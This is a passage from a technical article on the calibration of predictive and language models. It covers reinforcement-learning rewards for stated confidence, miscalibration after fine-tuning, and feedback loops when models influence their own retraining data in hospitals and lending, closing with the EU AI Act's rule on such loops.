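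The improvement came mainly from the reward, not from asking the model to think about its uncertainty. When the model with the right-or-wrong reward had to analyse its doubts before stating its confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 37 to 34 points. Without this analysis, the new model's ECE rose from 3 to 9 points, but its average reply shrank from 249 tokens to 113, which may be a reasonable trade where speed matters.

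Damani and colleagues also tried warming up the mathematics model on 500 written examples of reasoning about uncertainty. This improved calibration on other subjects, lowering the ECE from 25 to 18 points, but accuracy on those subjects fell to 43.8%, below that of the untrained model.

### Training only the confidence

Bani-Harouni and colleagues had their model answer a question and then rate its confidence from 0 to 10, and they rewarded only the rating. Because the model could not gain by changing its answer, they could safely use the logarithmic score. They limited the score near 0% and 100% to keep it finite.

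On trivia questions like those used in training, the ECE of Llama-3-8B fell from 34.6 to 2.3 points and its AUC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, while its accuracy stayed at 63%. The ECE also fell for four other models of three to nine billion parameters, but three of them still had an ECE between 9 and 15 points.

The results on other subjects were mixed. On medical exam questions, the ECE fell from 44.8 to 11.5 points. On common-sense questions, it rose from 28.2 to 29.3 points, although the AUC improved from 0.54 to 0.64. Accuracy there was 71.6%, so overconfidence could account for at most 28.4 points of the ECE, and some of the error must have been underconfidence. Training on hard trivia may have taught the model to doubt its answers to questions that the multiple-choice format made easier.

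A probe is a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal values whether an answer is right. It did slightly better on trivia, with an ECE of 1.9 points, but it transferred worse, with an ECE of 21.0 points on the medical questions and 48.2 on the common-sense ones. In both studies, a model that learned to state its own confidence usually transferred better than a separate confidence model.

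Estimating confidence from agreement between repeated samples requires no training and had an ECE of 11.3 points on trivia and an AUC of 0.82. It may be good enough for a developer who can generate several answers to every question. The trained model uses only a few extra tokens per answer, but each training run took seven days on one graphics processor.

Later work mostly varies the reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) again subtracts a Brier score from the reward for a correct answer. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) replaces the right-or-wrong target with an uncertainty estimate based on entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. It compares this with a reward based on the Brier score alone.

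Some methods try to train without correct answers. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) uses the model's own token-level confidence as the reward and reports better calibration with no loss of accuracy on arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. But *From the Inside Out* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found a problem with rewarding a model for giving its own most common answer. Agreement between samples quickly rose to its upper limit without a matching rise in accuracy. If agreement were used to measure confidence, the model would have appeared more certain of its wrong answers as well as its right ones.

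### Fine-tuning on a small task

Many organisations don't run preference training themselves but fine-tune a finished language model on a small set of labelled examples from their own task. Those labels correct the model, but the training loss can still reward excessive confidence, as it does in image classifiers.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners*, fine-tuned Flan-T5, an instruction-following model, on small samples from several classification tasks. The effect on calibration differed greatly between them:

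| Task | Score, before → after | ECE, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, five grades | 42.0 → 46.3 | 14.2 → 40.3 |
| Hate speech | 37.1 → 58.0 | 31.8 → 35.4 |
| Political manifestos | 14.5 → 35.8 | 43.2 → 20.1 |
| Customer intents | 29.2 → 80.0 | 23.1 → 1.1 |

Fine-tuning did the most harm on film reviews, where it improved the answers least, and helped most on customer intents, where the original model did badly. Hate speech fits this pattern less well, because the score rose by 21 points but the ECE still increased slightly. Li and colleagues suspect that the outcome depends partly on whether the model's earlier training had included the task. If it had, further examples mostly made the model more certain. Averaging predictions over different prompts and examples reduced the ECE by an average of 43% without lowering performance.

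In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) report that during fine-tuning, the ECE of both image and language models reached its lowest point early and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. After ordinary fine-tuning on the harder part of ARC, a collection of school science questions, Llama3-8B had an accuracy of 81.3% and an ECE of 17.2 points.

Their remedy has three steps:

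1. Fine-tune the model as usual and use validation data to choose an early version with good calibration.
2. Freeze a copy of that version.
3. Continue with a penalty whenever the new predictions move too far from those of the frozen copy, or from probabilities based on how close each case lies to the typical case of each class in the copy's internal features.

This lowered the ECE on the hard ARC questions to 3.6 points, with an accuracy of 80.9%. When a later, more accurate version replaced the early one as the reference, the ECE was 9.7 points.

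Xie and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on the easier ARC questions and tested it on three other datasets. The table gives accuracy followed by ECE.

| Test questions | Ordinary fine-tuning | Label smoothing | Early version as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, harder part | 79.8 / 18.3 | 76.2 / 18.7 | 77.6 / 9.3 |
| SciQ | 92.4 / 6.7 | 90.9 / 5.0 | 92.2 / 2.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.1 / 25.4 | 72.2 / 21.8 | 73.1 / 12.5 |

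With ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy plus expected calibration error (ECE) comes to about 98% or 99% on all three datasets. If the model was overconfident throughout, that sum is its average confidence, which hardly changed even though accuracy ranged from 92% down to 72%. The new method cut ECE by roughly half or more, but accuracy fell two points on the harder ARC questions, and the remaining ECE of 12.5 points on CommonsenseQA is still large. The main comparisons also leave out temperature scaling, which would have taken much less work to try.

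A developer with a small task can apply the main finding without the full method by saving versions of the model during fine-tuning and keeping the one with the best Brier score on held-out cases. Those cases should include kinds of questions that the fine-tuning data doesn't cover if users will ask them.

### Questions about later events

All these experiments used questions whose answers existed before the models' training ended, so they provide little evidence of how well calibrated a language model is on later events. One problem is that nobody knows the answer to a forecasting question when it is asked. A separate problem is that the answer to a question about the present may have changed since the training data was collected.

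The second problem is a form of concept drift. Suppose a model names the chief executives of about 95% of companies correctly when its training data end, and assigns its answers 95% confidence. If 2% of the companies replace their chief executive each month, only about 75% of its answers are still right after a year. The model still assigns them 95% confidence, so it is overconfident by 20 points, even if it was perfectly calibrated at release.

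Web search can supply the new names, but Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing conclusive. An auditor should therefore test the whole system with search switched on, and group the questions by how long after the training cutoff their answers became known. To audit forecasts, the auditor needs a full record of predictions made before the outcomes are known, as with a model that changes continuously.

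## When the model's use distorts the data it is retrained on

Suppose a hospital's model predicts a 30% risk of kidney failure for each of 1,000 patients. Staff treat everyone whose predicted risk is above 20%, and the treatment reduces the number of these patients who develop kidney failure from 300 to 150. The developer retrains the model on the new outcomes, and it now predicts a 15% risk for similar patients. Because that is below 20%, staff stop treating them, and 300 of the next 1,000 develop kidney failure.

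Both versions fitted their training data correctly, but the first estimated the risk without the alert, while the second estimated the risk when staff receive the alert and act on it. The second version's estimate of 15% is right only while the treatment continues. Once it stops, the retrained model is 85% confident that a patient will avoid kidney failure but right only 70% of the time, so it is overconfident by 15 points.

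A routine audit would have made this mistake more likely. While the original model was in use, it predicted a rate of 30% and the audit would have found an observed rate of 15%, which gives a calibration intercept of −0.89. A fall in the base rate could produce the same numbers, and in that case lowering the predictions would be the right correction.

Treatment is only one way a model can distort its future training data. A bank that rejects an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid. Some "new" labels are also just copies of the model's own answers.

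### Updating after successful treatment

Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) argue in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* that the better a model and its associated treatments work, the faster the model appears to degrade. They warn that refitting may not always be the best response. An automatic updating system, such as the one Jenkins and colleagues propose, could therefore learn the effect of treatment and mistake it for a change in the patients.

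Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, express the difference in symbols. With X for a patient's recorded features and Y for the outcome, the first score ρ₀ estimates

E[Y | X],

while a score fitted after its release estimates

E[Y | X, do(ρ₀)],

where do(ρ₀) means calculating the first score and giving it to people who can act on it. Replacing ρ₀ with the new score removes the condition under which the new score was correct.

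The error can also affect a single weight. Suppose a drug raises the risk of emergency admission, and doctors respond to the model's score by taking patients off the drug. If the developer records who was taking the drug in January and who was admitted later in the year, many of the patients recorded as taking it will have stopped by February. The refitted model will underestimate the drug's danger.

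Liley and colleagues also simulated a case in which a better-fitting method gave worse results. The first score was crude, assigning each person one of only two risks. The second used logistic regression, which matched the true relation. When nobody acted on the scores, the average error was 12.4 percentage points for the first and 5.6 for the second. When people acted on the first score and the second was trained on the resulting data, the second score's average error was 19.7 points, even when compared with people's risk while the first score was in use. Compared with their untreated risk, it was 21.5 points. A team that saw only these results might reject the better method.

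The simulated interventions were strong, and they raised the risk of low-scoring people by moving resources away from them. Real effects may be much smaller. Ordinary updating is also safe when nobody acts on the score, for example when doctors use it only to tell patients their prognosis.

### Whether repeated retraining settles

With a treatment limit of 20%, the kidney model would alternate between 30% and 15% for as long as the developer kept retraining it. A gentler response by staff can stop this. Suppose they adjust their effort smoothly, so that each percentage point of predicted risk lowers the actual risk by half a point:

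actual risk = 30% − 0.5 × predicted risk.

The successive predictions are then 30%, 15%, 22.5% and 18.75%, and they eventually settle at 20%. The model is then calibrated to the outcomes that occur when it is used, because 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk have kidney failure.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. They call a model stable if retraining on the data its own use produces would return the same model. They prove that repeated retraining reaches a single stable model if

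ε < γ / β.

Here ε limits how far the data move when the model's parameters change, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the parameters or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the kidney example with squared error as the loss, γ/β is 1 and ε is 0.5, so the distance halves each round. If staff responded twice as strongly, ε would be 1 and the predictions would alternate between 30% and 0%. A fixed treatment threshold violates the condition, because a tiny change in the prediction can change the treatment.

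*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that the guarantee no longer holds if any one of its assumptions fails. Neural networks usually lack the required curvature, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

Perdomo and colleagues simulated retraining on credit records from 18,357 people. Applicants could change three features, such as their number of open credit lines, to lower their predicted risk of default, but these changes did not affect whether they defaulted. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly but failed to settle when they responded strongly. The theorem's condition held only for the weakest response tested.

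**A stable model isn't necessarily the most useful one.** In the smooth version of the kidney example, the original model's 30% prediction led to 150 cases per 1,000 patients. At the stable prediction of 20%, staff make less effort and there are 200 cases. Whether the 50 additional cases are acceptable depends on what the extra treatment to prevent them would cost. Liley and colleagues give an example in which a different score prevents slightly more events than the stable one for the same total cost of intervention.

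The model with the best Brier score is not always calibrated. Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a coin whose bias responds to the forecast. Suppose the chance of heads is 70% before anyone publishes a forecast, and each point by which the forecast exceeds 50% adds 0.2 points to that chance. A forecast of 75% is stable and calibrated because it matches the chance it produces, and its Brier score is 0.188. A forecast of 83% raises the true chance to only 77%, so it is overconfident by more than 6 points, but it gets a better score of 0.183 because it makes the outcome more predictable.

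Older data can help retraining to settle. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that training on data from several earlier deployments reaches a stable model in a broader class of problems than training on the latest data alone. In the version of the kidney example that alternates between 30% and 0%, training on the last two rounds together would bring the predictions to 15%. But if patients are also changing for other reasons, the developer has to work out how much of the difference between rounds comes from the model.

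### Predictions that bring about the outcome

The opposite problem occurs when a poor prognosis leads staff to withhold treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO only above 10%, so these patients don't receive it and die. After retraining, the model predicts a 0% chance. Even if ECMO improves, the hospital's data cannot show the improvement, because none of these patients receive it.

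This kind of harm can look like success in a standard audit. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that has always given radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer but decides to reserve it for those with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours lose the treatment because their prognosis is worse, even though their tumours respond to it better.

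Suppose that with radiotherapy, 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing tumours survive for six months. Without it, survival in the fast-growing group falls to 20%. If the groups are equally large, withholding radiotherapy from the fast-growing group causes 100 extra deaths per 1,000 patients within six months. Yet the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because the difference in survival between the groups has grown.

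van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove a surprising result about calibration. If a frozen model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it for treatment decisions, those decisions made no difference to outcomes. Either the treatment stayed the same, or it changed only for patients on whom it had no effect. The proof covers a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature and an earlier policy of treating everyone or no one. In a real hospital, a rise in the patients' underlying risk could hide a benefit, so steady calibration doesn't prove that a model is useless. But a loss of calibration after release may be a sign that the model is working.

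In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated repeated retraining on 31,269 intensive care stays from 1996 to 2019, in which about 10% of patients died. They assumed that when the model wrongly predicted death and the clinician trusted it, the patient received palliative care instead of treatment and died. They therefore changed that patient's label from "survived" to "died" before the next update.

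With correct labels, a regularly updated random forest ranked patients much better than one trained on the first two years of data and then frozen, but the frozen model did better with the altered labels. In a test with logistic regression, the AUC remained stable while the model wrongly flagged more and more survivors and its calibration worsened.

Adam and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation is a worst case. Their models initially flagged 20% of survivors. If clinicians always trusted such a model, 180 of the 900 patients in every 1,000 who would otherwise survive would die, raising mortality from 10% to 28%. When clinicians trusted the model only sometimes, the errors grew more slowly.

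The choice of training data also made a large difference. Refitting on only the past year of data was one of the worst methods tested, although earlier work had recommended it for adapting to changes in hospital records. Errors grew most slowly when the developer kept the original training data, which was collected before the model could influence anyone's care.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

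A lender sees repayments only from the people it accepts. Suppose its model predicts a 30% risk of default for each of 1,000 applicants, and loan officers accept the 200 who make the best impression at interview. Only 10% of those 200 default. If the interview notes aren't added to the training data, the retrained model predicts a 10% risk for all similar applicants. The lender then accepts all of the next 1,000, and 30% default.

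If the officers used only recorded features, the model would remain correct for the kinds of people they accept but learn nothing about the kinds they reject. The bank eventually discovers from defaults that it has been too lenient, but it has no repayment records for rejected applicants that could show it has been too strict. The model can therefore keep overestimating one group's risk through any number of updates.

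Adam and colleagues describe a 2018 analysis of the same problem in a policing model that sent officers to areas in proportion to the crimes discovered there. More officers discover more crimes, so even a slight difference between two areas could eventually lead the model to send all the officers to one of them. In medicine, *Feedback Loop Failure Modes in Medical Diagnosis* describes how diagnosing a disease more readily in some patients than in others can distort the evidence that guides later diagnoses.

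Sometimes an organisation can prevent the problem by checking everyone. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* (Reynard, Martin and colleagues, 2021) sets out a plan to update T-MACS, a score that English hospitals use to judge whether chest pain is due to a heart attack. The update would use data from about 14,000 visits by patients whose care T-MACS had guided. Under T-MACS, a patient whose probability of a heart attack is below 2% can go home after one blood test, so a missed heart attack might have counted as a correct prediction. To avoid this, the plan relies on a rule that every patient has two blood tests three hours apart, whatever the score. Many people therefore stay longer and have a second test they don't need.

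### Labels copied from the model

Reviewers who see the model's answer before giving their own often adopt it, so some of their labels repeat the model's output. A developer can also train on model output deliberately, by using a model to label new cases or by training a language model on text that an earlier one wrote.

Retraining a calibrated model on its own answers can make it overconfident. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 70%, and A is right in 70% of such cases. If the developer labels each case with the model's most likely answer, all the labels are A. A model trained on them learns to give A a probability of nearly 100%, but A is still right only 70% of the time. Adding more of these labels would make the model more certain without making it more accurate. Yang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they rewarded a language model for giving its own most common answer.

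Drawing labels at random, 70% A and 30% B, avoids this jump but lets chance errors build up. With 100 labels, the share of A in the first round typically differs from 70% by about 5 points, and the next model starts from that share. If each new model learns only from the last one's labels, no outside data corrects the error, and the probability of A eventually reaches 0% or 100%. Rare answers disappear sooner. An answer with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of not appearing among 100 labels, and after that it cannot return.

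Larger samples slow this process, and independent data can stop it. If half of each round's examples come from people who have not seen the model's answers, the average error halves every round. The developer can ensure this mix only if the records show which examples are independent.

### Randomly withholding the model

The most direct way to measure the risk without an alert is to withhold the alert from a random group. Liley and colleagues recommend this hold-out group when the developer can neither control the interventions nor measure patients again after treatment. A model trained only on the held-out patients estimates the same quantity as the original model, but from current data.

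In the kidney example, withholding the alert from 5% of the 1,000 patients would lead to seven or eight extra cases of kidney failure. The 95% interval for the untreated risk would still extend about 13 points either side of 30%. Reducing that to 4 points would require withholding the alert from about 525 patients, which would cause nearly 80 extra cases. An ethics committee would probably reject this if doctors already knew the treatment worked.

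Preliminary results from a randomised trial suggest that the CONCERN early warning system reduced mortality by 35.6%, according to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*. Withholding alerts from a system like that just to keep its training data clean would be hard to defend. The objection to withholding them is much weaker for the blood-test alerts that Corbin and colleagues studied.

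The best time to create a hold-out group is before anyone knows whether the model helps. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial, in which some caregivers, chosen at random, receive the model and others do not. The trial shows whether using the model improves outcomes, and the group without the model provides data that the model has not affected. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

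A lender can create a similar group by accepting a small random share of the applicants it would normally reject. Accepting 100 people with a 30% risk of default would lead to about 30 defaults. The lender would lose money, and the borrowers who default may be left with debts they can't repay.

### Recording and modelling treatment

If withholding the model is unacceptable, the developer has to infer what would have happened without it. That requires recording who saw the score, which treatment followed and when. Liley and colleagues also suggest measuring patients again after the intervention. In the drug example, a second record in February would show who had stopped taking the drug.

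Adding a "treated" column to the training data isn't enough. Suppose half the patients look frail and have a 40% risk of kidney failure if untreated, while the others have a 20% risk. Staff treat only the frail patients, which halves their risk to 20%. Treated and untreated patients now have the same failure rate, so the treatment appears useless. The developer can correct this only if the data record frailty, or something that closely reflects it.

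Models for prediction under intervention estimate a patient's risk separately with and without a given treatment. The kidney model would then report a risk of 30% without treatment and 15% with it, and staff could see why treatment should continue. Balcarcel and colleagues say that these models should ideally be trained on data from randomised trials. Training them on ordinary records requires assuming that the records include every important reason for treating one patient and not another, and this assumption cannot be proved from the records themselves.

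A developer may be able to take the treatment effect from an earlier trial. If that trial found that treatment halves the risk, an observed risk of 15% among treated patients implies an untreated risk of 30%. But if treatment now removes only a third of the risk, the untreated risk is 22.5%, and the model's estimate would be too high.

Another option is to keep the original score and use the new one alongside it. Staff would continue to treat patients based on the 30% prediction, then use the 15% prediction to decide who needs further help. The new score then means what it did in its training data. Liley and colleagues show that under simplified conditions, repeating this brings everyone towards the same level of risk. However, the cost of the added interventions may be very high, and in some of their simulations the predictions behaved chaotically.

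Simple filtering can reduce the damage when the developer has no treatment records. In Adam and colleagues' simulation, discarding every new case that the model had flagged worked almost as well as knowing exactly which labels were wrong. Discarding only the flagged cases with the lowest confidence worked less well. But removing all flagged cases leaves the model with no new data on the patients it rates as most at risk.

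Hospitals still need to monitor outcomes directly, whichever of these methods they use. Van Amsterdam and colleagues criticise American and European regulators for concentrating on predictive performance after a model's release. A hospital should also track how many patients it treats and how many are harmed. Even then, comparing outcomes before and after release can mislead, because other aspects of care may also have changed.

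### Marking where labels came from

A provenance mark records how a label was produced. For each case, it should give the model version, the predicted probability, the source of the label, and whether any person who supplied it had seen the model's answer. If the label is an outcome, the mark should also record whether the prediction influenced the treatment. The developer can then exclude labels copied from the model's answers from calibration tests and give them less weight in training.

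These marks take staff time, and nobody can reliably add them years later. They also create a record of individual reviewers' behaviour, which an employer could misuse. And they make it tempting to discard every label that agrees with the model as a possible copy, which would leave a log of mostly errors.

### The EU rule on feedback loops

Under Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs. They must also address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. The Act leaves the choice of measures to the developer and does not specifically require a hold-out group or provenance marks.

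The wording fits a system that updates itself while in use. It may not cover a frozen model that the developer replaces once a year with a retrained version, although the kidney example shows that the danger is the same.

The original Act was to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to those in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so developers should check the latest consolidated text for the date that applies to their system.
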